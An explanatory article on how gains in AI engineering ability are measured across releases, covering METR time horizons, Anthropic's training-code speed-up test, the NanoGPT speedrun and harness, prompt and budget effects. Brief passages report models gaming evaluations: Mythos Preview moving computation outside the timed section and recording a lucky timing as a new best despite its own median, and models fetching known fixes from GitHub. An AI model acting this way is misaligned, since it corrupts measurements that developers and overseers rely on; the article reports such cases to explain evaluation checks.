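# How AI models' gains on engineering tasks are measured from one release to the next, and how to read the trend

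## What an improvement curve shows and the terms needed to read it

An improvement curve charts how successive AI models perform on the same kind of work. The horizontal axis shows each model's release date, and the vertical axis shows its result on a set of tasks. Each model contributes one point. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes data of this kind, listing the benchmark, model, release date and score for each result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude 2 scored 35% (July 2023), Claude 3 Opus 47% (February 2024) and Grok 4 87% (July 2025).

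Many of the most closely watched curves track performance on software and machine-learning engineering tasks instead of exam questions, partly because AI developers use that kind of work to build their next models. Developers plot curves for their own models, and outside evaluators plot them for models from several developers. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it to Moore's Law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, and describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

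### Tasks that a computer can grade

The most familiar engineering task is fixing a bug. In SWE-bench, a standard test of this skill, the model receives a real open-source codebase and bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains. Another common task is making a program faster. Anthropic gives each of its new models the same code for training a small AI model and has it cut the running time. Some tasks require the model to do the training itself. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR takes part of its task suite from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning problems on which most human experts can make progress in a full eight hours.

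Other tasks require building a tool from a specification. *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one from METR, in which the solver writes payment-processing code that matches transactions across time zones and currencies without letting duplicates through. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, according to METR's data.

A computer can grade all of these tasks by checking whether tests pass, timing the code, or measuring the trained model's accuracy. Evaluators need automatic grading because they have so many attempts to grade. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times for every model, about a thousand runs in all, and its staff closely read only the runs that look like cheating. Automatic grading also holds a model released next year to the same standard as one released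 last year.

Automatic scoring narrows the range of tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that it restricts the format of solutions and tends to remove open-endedness and value judgements. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried work. A second effect may matter more for the slope of the curve. Epoch AI points out that tasks with checkable answers are natural targets for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful outcomes. Developers can therefore train most easily on the tasks that are easiest to plot, and progress on those tasks may well run ahead of progress on engineering as a whole.

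### One point, taken apart

For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours. Lee (2026) examines this estimate at length in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

A *release* is a model version that became available on a known date, such as Opus 4.6. Sometimes there is more than one date to choose from. For example, Anthropic's charts of its own work mark Claude Mythos Preview twice, once when staff gained access and again when the model came out.

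The *frontier* is the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date. Opus 4.6 moved it with a figure twice that of GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. Most releases don't move the frontier. In Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 40% in May 2024, three months after Claude 3 Opus had reached 47%. A line through frontier models therefore tracks only record-holders and is a poor guide to the typical model on sale.

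A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, such as the 228 tasks that METR used at the time. The *harness* is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, prompts, memory handling and retry rules. METR calls this a scaffold and picks one for each model after trial runs, from options that include the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The *budget* is the limit on the time, money, attempts or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes) that the model may use on a task. METR limits the tokens and time for each run, then checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that runs out fails a task it might have finished.

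*Headroom* is how much a model's score can still improve before it reaches the maximum on a test. A model that solves 95% of a benchmark has at most five percentage points of headroom. Lee reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which left METR with little evidence of how much harder a task the model could have solved. A benchmark has reached *saturation* when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to tell models apart. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described its suite as nearly saturated.

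### Four vertical axes, and "twice as good" on each

Some curves plot a speed-up factor, which is how many times faster the finished program runs than the code the model started from. If the original takes an hour, a score of 2 means 30 minutes and a score of 4 means 15. Doubling the score always halves the running time, but this ratio compares the speeds of programs rather than the abilities of models. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a mediocre optimiser can score high if that code is wasteful.

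Other curves plot the percentage of tasks solved. Going from 20% to 40% means solving twice as many tasks, but a model at 60% can't double its score. Near the top, counting failures is often more informative. A move from 90% to 95% adds about a twentieth to the score but halves the number of failures. Neither figure measures how much the model's skill has grown. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to a maths test on which one person gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four. The first is probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that scores at the extremes can't even rank models, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and a superb one both score 100%.

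METR's axis is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is 50% (or another stated rate). If the horizon rises from one hour to two, the model now has a 50% predicted success rate on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time; METR says that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different gains in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes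 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The last kind of axis is an index score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its zero and unit are conventions, like those of the Celsius scale, so its scores can't show that one model is "twice as good" as another, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch AI changed the scale. Readers can compare gaps in points, although Lewis argues that even whether two gaps are equal depends on assumptions in the statistical model behind the index.

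The same test results can show a small or a large improvement, depending on which measure is on the vertical axis. Lewis finds that on METR's suite, each additional six percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model that solves 56% of the tasks when its predecessor solved 50% has therefore improved by 12% in tasks solved and by about 100% in time horizon.

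Lewis extends this argument with the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes). The gap of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so anyone who treats minutes of horizon as units of capability has to conclude that one version update outweighed all previous progress in AI, which seems absurd. Lewis partly grants the reply that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. But this makes the horizon a measure of economic usefulness, and it works only to the extent that the test tasks resemble paid work. Changing the axis mostly preserves the ranking of models but changes the sizes of the gaps between them, and the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" depends on those sizes.

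### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 11 to 12. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 6 to 12.

Lee lists METR's estimates for four models: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a linear axis with one centimetre per hour, GPT-4 sits less than a millimetre above the bottom, o1 at 7 millimetres, GPT-5 at 3 centimetres and Opus 4.6 at 12 centimetres, so the curve looks flat and then rises steeply. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling equal height, which spreads out the early models. The steps from each model to the next are then 3.3, 2.2 and 2 doublings.

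The reason for drawing the chart this way is that steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. If a quantity starts at h₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it stands at

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

and its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/d, which rises by the same amount every day. A steeper line means a shorter *doubling time* d. An upward bend means that growth is faster than exponential. A downward bend means that the doubling time is lengthening, though the quantity itself may still be growing by more hours each year than it did before.

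On a logarithmic axis, the curve through Lee's four models bends upwards. The steps between them took about 21, 8 and 6 months, or roughly 6, 4 and 3 months per doubling. A logarithmic axis also makes large uncertainties look small. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 15 months of progress.

Doubling times are hard to compare by intuition, and it helps to turn them into growth per year. A year contains 365/d doublings, so

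yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

Anthropic reports that the length of tasks models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. Over two years, a task length of one hour would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one. METR's "7 months" is rounded from 196 days, but seven months is about 213 days, and doubling every 196 days gives a yearly factor of 3.6 instead of 3.3.

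The doubling time in days is 365 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 110 days. This conversion makes sense for speed-up factors and time horizons. It doesn't suit percentages, which can't keep doubling because they have a ceiling, or an index with an arbitrary zero, which has no doubling time.

### Three questions to ask of any curve

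The points on an improvement curve should allow a *like-for-like comparison*, in which the model changes but the tasks, harness, budget and scoring do not, or in which somebody has measured the effect of changing them. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its task suite and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models themselves had not changed. Because older models went down and newer ones went up, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131 (on slightly different sets of models).

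METR's revised estimates covered 14 models, 11 of them at the frontier when they came out, but these points are not fully independent. Two of the 14 are versions of GPT-4, with horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and all the models faced the same tasks, so one badly designed task can shift many points together. With so few points, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting date. METR's doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024, before a correction it made that March. At those rates, horizons would grow by factors of 3.6 and 17 a year, respectively.

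Some kinds of work lie outside METR's test. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour, and says its two-hour tasks would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor. In actual work, success varies greatly with the kind of job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate inside the company was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results on tasks that call for judgement, including designing new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable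 Tasks* (2026).

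## One fixed task given to every new model

The cleanest way to compare models is to give each new one the same task. Anthropic asks each model to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. METR (2026) reported a similar exercise in July, using training code that experts had been improving for two years, and the best model gained about 1.5%. Most of the gap between 52x and 1.5% probably comes from differences in the starting code rather than in the models.

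### How the training-code test works

The model starts with a working program that trains a small language model on a CPU instead of the graphics chips developers normally use. It must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Without those checks, the easiest way to speed up training would be to do less of it. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The code might be slow because it repeats a calculation whose result never changes, or because it leaves most of the processor's cores idle. Anthropic says it uses the task because there are many possible improvements and they differ widely in size.

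The score is a speed-up factor. In the Claude 4 system card (the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic calls its figure the "average best speedup", which suggests that it takes the fastest version from each run and then averages over runs. This average can be well below the best single run. Opus 4 averaged 2.993x, although at least one of its runs exceeded 4x.

An expert's reference solution reaches 4x, which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of skilled human work. The 4x mark was originally part of a safety check. As long as models fell short of it, Anthropic could argue that they could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. Opus 4 fell short, but the next three models in the table passed easily. The system card for Mythos Preview lists their scores together.

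| Model | Release | Average speed-up | What a one-hour program would take | Halvings of the running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.99x | 20 min | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.53x | 3 min 38 s | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34x | 1 min 46 s | 5.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 51.91x | 1 min 9 s | 5.7 |

Other models also took the test. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out with Opus 4, averaged 1.875x and generally did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also has a section on the test. Some secondary accounts date the Opus 4 result to May 2024, a year too early, which more than doubles the interval to Mythos Preview.

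For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 30 trials of every evaluation in this group, but its training-code test entries for the other three models don't include the number of trials behind each average. A few very good runs can also raise an average of ratios. If 29 runs reached 30x and one reached 150x, the average would be 34x, the same as the published figure for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic checks the record of every run for cheating and other faults, and it excluded invalid trials from the Mythos Preview average. In this test, the model moved the real computation into a function that the program called outside the timed section, so the timed section only had to look up the answer. Timing tests are reliable only with checks like these, which become more necessary as models get better at finding gaps in the tests.

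### Why the speed-up doubles faster than ability

The growth rate is easy to work out from the first and last rows:

51.91 / 2.993 ≈ 17.3

log₂ 17.3 ≈ 4.1 doublings

11 months / 4.1 ≈ 2.7 months per doubling

This doubling time of 2.7 months is shorter than the roughly four months Anthropic gives for task length, but it doesn't mean that Claude's ability to do this work doubles that often.

One reason is that speed-ups multiply. Suppose a program contains several independent faults, each of which doubles its running time. Fixing one gives a 2x speed-up, fixing two gives 4x and fixing five gives 32x. Fixing a sixth doubles the score to 64x, although the model found only one more fault. The last column of the table expresses each speed-up as a number of halvings of the running time, which is 5.7 for Mythos Preview, 1.6 for Opus 4 and 2 for the human expert. By this count Mythos Preview did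 3.6 times as much as Opus 4, although its speed-up was 17 times as large. Halvings don't measure skill exactly either, because the sixth fault may be much harder to find than the first, but they show why improvements that accumulate linearly look exponential when plotted as a speed-up factor.

The starting code can also change the comparison between models. If 54 minutes of the one-hour program's running time come from a blunder that most programmers would spot, removing it before the test cuts the running time to 6 minutes. If Mythos Preview still gets the program down to 1 minute 9 seconds, its score drops from 52x to about 5x. Opus 4 can't score below 1x, since it could return the code unchanged. The ratio between the two models' scores therefore falls from 17 to at most about 5, even though neither model has changed.

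Finally, the score has a physical limit, because training the small model takes some arithmetic and a processor can do only so much per second. A better method may need less arithmetic, but the running time can't reach zero. If the fastest possible version of the one-hour program took 20 seconds, the highest possible score would be 180x. That is 1.8 doublings above Mythos Preview's score, a gap that would close in less than five months at the recent rate. The curve would then go flat, regardless of progress in AI generally.

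Anthropic recommends comparing the models with each other and with a human, who needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. It warns readers not to anchor on the absolute multiple or read it as a speed-up of real training runs. The ranking of the models is reasonably secure because the four averages are far apart. It is also reasonably secure to say that recent models go well beyond what an expert does in a working day on this task.

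The human comparison has only one point, so it doesn't show how long an expert would need to reach 52x. In a related test, the task is to speed up a kernel, a short program that does one heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a person needs about 1 hour to reach 4x, 8 hours to reach 200x and 40 hours to reach 300x. Going from 200x to 300x therefore takes about 32 hours, compared with about seven for going from 4x to 200x. If the training-code test behaves similarly, the gain from 34x to 52x could represent more human work than all the earlier gains combined, but it could also represent much less.

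Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of optimisation within a clearly defined experiment. But in the system card that reports the 52x result, Anthropic judges that Mythos Preview does not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR chose a program with far less room for improvement. It comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics chips. An entry counts once the model reaches a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text it hasn't seen (a validation loss of 3.28). Contestants may change almost anything else, including the model's design and the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

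METR gave six AI models the code for record 78, from March 2026, which trained in 85.56 seconds. People had made most of the improvements up to that point, though a few, such as record 72, came from AI. Each model worked alone for up to five days, with 32 chips for experiments and up to $10,000 to spend on chips and tokens combined.

Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but METR found no speedup when it timed their final programs again.

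This can happen by chance. The same program takes slightly different times on different runs, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were just lucky. METR therefore re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. Anthropic describes a blatant case from a separate optimisation job, in which Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished, mostly on identical code, to try to get a better reading. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave the stable median as about 7.58. The 1.4% difference is nearly as large as Opus 4.8's entire gain on the speedrun. An error of this size makes no noticeable difference to a score of 52x, but it can account for the whole measured gain on code that is already well optimised.

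The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes. He would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas, which account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the gains are roughly 0.9% and 0.5% respectively. His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of feeding text to the chips, which the model found by studying the timing of its own training steps. He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes as brittle, such as Opus 4.8's trick of training past the planned end and stopping as soon as the model being trained reaches the target.

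### The expenditure horizon

To compare these gains with human work, METR estimated what a 1% speed-up costs when people do the work. It interviewed two of the most productive contributors about six of their records, which took 142 hours and produced a total speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The result was 10 hours for each 1%, or about 16 after METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess lower than the contributors. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

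An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a human with the same budget. If a(E) is the percentage gain that the agent has made after spending E dollars, the horizon is the value of E for which

a(E) = E / 2,500

Opus 4.8 has a horizon of $3,300. After spending that much, it had gained about 1.3%, the same as $3,300 of human work would have achieved. With $10,000, a human would gain about 4%, while Opus 4.8 stayed near 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon is $2,300, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 have horizons of zero. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at $250,000, so even the largest of these horizons is small by comparison.

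METR argues that starting Opus 4.8 afresh each time it reached its horizon wouldn't help, and compares the problem to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, a second copy will find them already bare, and a person has to pick the rest. The expenditure horizon depends on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do. If they ever stop doing so, the two lines won't cross and there will be no horizon to measure.

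The horizon is also much less certain than the percentages behind it. METR recalculated it for other values of the human cost. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400, so a tenfold change in one doubtful input changes the horizon by a factor of 120. The higher figure is also above the $10,000 limit on a run, so METR can't have observed the lines crossing there. At the lowest human cost, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead, at $160. The gains of 0%, 1% and 1.5% are more reliable for comparing releases, since they don't depend on anyone's memory of how long a record took.

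### How much of the gap is headroom

The speedrun's history shows how much the starting point can change the score. Opus 4.8 finished with a program that takes about 84 seconds, which is a gain of 1.5% over record 78 and about 32 times as fast as the 45-minute program of May 2024. Most of that 32-fold speedup came from the people who set the first 78 records, but if a test began with the old code, the model would get credit for every known technique it put back in.

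The human figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the two tests differ in headroom. Because speed-ups multiply, any gain can be counted as a number of successive 1% gains. A 4x speed-up equals about 140 of them, so an expert on Anthropic's test makes a 1% gain every two to three and a half minutes. On the speedrun, a 1% gain takes 16 hours. By this measure, Anthropic's starting code is between 280 and 560 times as easy to improve.

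The gap between the models is similar in size. Mythos Preview's 52x speedup equals almost 400 compounded gains of 1%, about 265 times the one and a half that Opus 4.8 achieved on the speedrun. Headroom could therefore account for the whole gap. The calculation is crude because experts would slow down after reaching 4x and the speedrun contributors' hours are guesses. But it shows that the gap can be explained without assuming that Opus 4.8 is a far weaker engineer than Mythos Preview or that one of the tests is broken.

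Headroom can come from applying known techniques or from inventing new ones. In an earlier note on the speedrun, METR (2026) sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Some contributors applied an existing tool, such as a newer version of the software library PyTorch (record 7). Others invented something, such as the Muon optimiser, a new method for adjusting a model during training (record 3). Up to about record 19, contributors mostly borrowed or adapted known techniques, and a 1% gain cost about $200 of their time. The cost then rose to about $2,500 and, to METR's surprise, stayed there while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. So headroom doesn't shrink smoothly. The big change came when contributors ran out of existing techniques and had to develop new ones. Starting from an unoptimised program mostly tests whether a model knows and can apply existing techniques, whereas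 starting from record 78 tests whether it can add to them.

METR tried an older starting point with more room for improvement, the five-minute record 12 from November 2024, but the models had seen later records in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR discarded those runs as evidence. When it asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of any, so it treats the later gains as real discoveries. Evaluators who use a public problem therefore face a tradeoff, because older code leaves more room for improvement but models are more likely to have seen later solutions in training.

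Other differences between the tests also affect the scores. Anthropic's model has to keep a program passing its checks, while a speedrun entry may change the training recipe, which takes more research and makes each trial noisier. Anthropic averages over repeated runs, at least for Opus 4.6, but METR had one long run per model. Earlier AI agents had already contributed to record 78 and may have used up the improvements that such agents find most easily. METR also thinks its harness was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that a better harness would have raised the final speed-ups much.

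The two published series have no model in common. The nearest pair is Opus 4, which reached 3x on Anthropic's test, and Opus 4.1, which found no improvement on the speedrun. METR also did not test the strongest models of that summer. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as missing. The results for older models still show an improvement between releases, from no gain to 1.5%, but a doubling time cannot be calculated from a starting value of zero.

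The speedrun is a better guide than the 52x result to whether AI is speeding up AI research, because developers have presumably already fixed the easy faults in their own training code. But the speedrun covers only autonomous work, and a person who uses an agent well might beat both results.

### A fixed set of judgement calls

Both tests fix the goal in advance and score the result by time. Researchers also have to choose what to try next, and timing can't measure how good that choice is. Anthropic has tried to measure this with a fixed set of moments from its own work.

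Anthropic picked 129 points from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each point, the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic showed each tested model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared that step with the researcher's. It chose Opus 4.5's step over the researcher's in 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

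Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that a model has better judgement than they do. When it ran the same test on another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. How often a model would win in everyday research depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they did so in a tenth of their decisions, and both sets of moments were representative, a model that scored 64% on the first set and 20% on the second would win about 24% of the time overall.

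The second set also serves as a check on the judge. The judge was itself a Claude model, and if it always favoured Claude models, it would have preferred them on this set too. But a single figure of about 20% can't rule out a subtler bias, in which the judge favours the style of newer models over that of older ones. Ruling that out would require knowing whether the control score also rose between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Hindsight probably also skewed the results, raising the models' scores on the first set and lowering them on the second, because the judge had information that the researcher's detour had failed, while nobody had tried the model's alternative.

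The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins out of 129, and sampling error alone gives each score a margin of 8 or 9 percentage points either way. Both models faced the same moments, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than those margins suggest. Anthropic calls the result an "early signal", which seems about right.

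## Keeping the tools, the budget and the scoring the same

Comparing models fairly takes more than giving them the same task, because between releases evaluators often update the software around the model, raise its spending limit, rewrite a prompt or repair a faulty task.

A change like this distorts the curve when it affects some points and not others. Suppose each new model solves 10 percentage points more of a benchmark than the last, and a better harness adds 5 points to any model's score. If the evaluator switches harness between two releases, the newer model appears to gain 15 points, and the curve between them is 50% too steep. Rerunning the older model in the new harness corrects the gap to 10 points. Rerunning older models is the basic check for nearly every problem below, but it isn't always possible. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of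 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

### The harness and its tools

Harnesses improve over time, so a curve that mixes old and new ones will usually be too steep. The size of the effect is disputed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites one study in which six harnesses differed by 23.8 points when running the same models, and another in which five differed by 27.4 points with a single model. In the second study, though, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some of the spread came from how well the researchers had connected each harness.

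Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

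There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. 34 attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set. So an evaluator can't measure a harness effect on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

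A single run can also suggest a harness effect that isn't there. In the first run on the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant if that run were considered alone. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference four times in five, while a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

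Harnesses matter more when the model has little working context. Sydney Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two ways of managing it. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the model stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first method and 72 with the second. Older models generally have less context, so a modern harness may help them more than it helps new ones. If so, a curve based on their original harnesses understates their ability. Evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter more for weaker models in general. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and found that lower-scoring models varied more between harnesses on one measure, but not in the share of tasks they solved completely.

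A neutral harness could also hold back the newest models if their developers trained them to work in a particular one. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. METR (2026) checked whether its own general-purpose harnesses had this problem by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own harnesses, and comparing the time horizons with its usual results. When METR resampled the data to allow for chance, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than METR's harness in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

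METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers in these runs because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. If METR hadn't checked the records, these rejections would have looked like a weakness of the new harness. Reading the runs where two harnesses' results differ most is an easy way to catch such faults.

Outside engineering, the gap can be far larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. News reports then compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the first harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

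Internet access deserves more suspicion than any other tool. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the real fix is often online. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If only newer models had web access, the trend would look too steep, and the network logs would show the difference in access. Other tools may matter surprisingly little. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. The same was true when they removed its shell.

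### Tuning the prompts

METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose each model's harness and fix spurious failures. These tasks are separate from the scored ones, so METR can't tune a prompt to the test itself. The choice of harness matters because different models do better in different ones. In METR's preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step.

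Giving each model its best setup is reasonable if every model gets a similar amount of tuning. But the newest model tends to get the most, while older scores are left unchanged, which makes the trend look steeper than it is. An outside evaluator who knows one developer's models better than another's can also bias a comparison this way. Evaluators can address this by recording how many setups they tried for each model and running at least one older model with the new prompts.

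### What a budget buys

A model's score also depends on its budget. As the budget grows, the share of tasks the model solves usually rises quickly, then flattens as the model runs out of tasks it can solve. METR estimates this curve from existing runs by counting every run that hasn't finished by a given number of tokens as a failure. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising somewhat near its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

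Cutting runs short after the fact differs slightly from giving the model a smaller token budget. METR tells its agents how many tokens they have left, and an agent told it has 8 million may plan differently from one told it has 1 million. An agent about to run out may also submit whatever it has, which produces a sudden rise in the score near the limit.

Which model looks better can depend on the budget. Suppose an older model solves 40% of tasks at $1 per task and 50% at $10, and does no better with a larger budget. A newer model solves 35% at $1, 60% at $10 and 70% at $100. The newer model is 5 points worse at $1, 10 points better at $10, and 20 points better if each model gets the budget at which it scores highest.

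Giving every model the same budget shows a buyer what the same money gets from each one, and it stops an evaluator from presenting higher spending as a better model. But a small equal budget can cut off new models that are good at using long runs, which flattens the trend. Giving each model its best budget shows what the model can do at all, which a safety evaluator needs to know because a determined user may spend more than the average customer. This method can make the trend too steep, since it combines better models with growing budgets. And if p(b) is still rising at the highest budget tested, the "best" budget only reflects where the evaluator stopped spending. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two methods by publishing p(b) for each model.

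Budgets that are equal in one unit can also be unequal in another. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 3 to 4 times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode and detected no gain in tasks solved, so a dollar limit would stop Claude Code much earlier than OpenCode. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Scores differed by 0 to 8 points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, though some of that may be because the harnesses count tokens differently. Two of the harnesses stopped after 40 turns, while the third had only a 15-minute time limit.

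From p(b), one can also work out how much less budget the newer model needs to match the older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) does this for people working with AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. This comparison doesn't need a scale for the quality of the script, because it uses only the time each group took to reach the same result. The study is a pilot of the method, though, and the factor applies to one task and one target.

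### The number of attempts

Extra attempts are another form of budget. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

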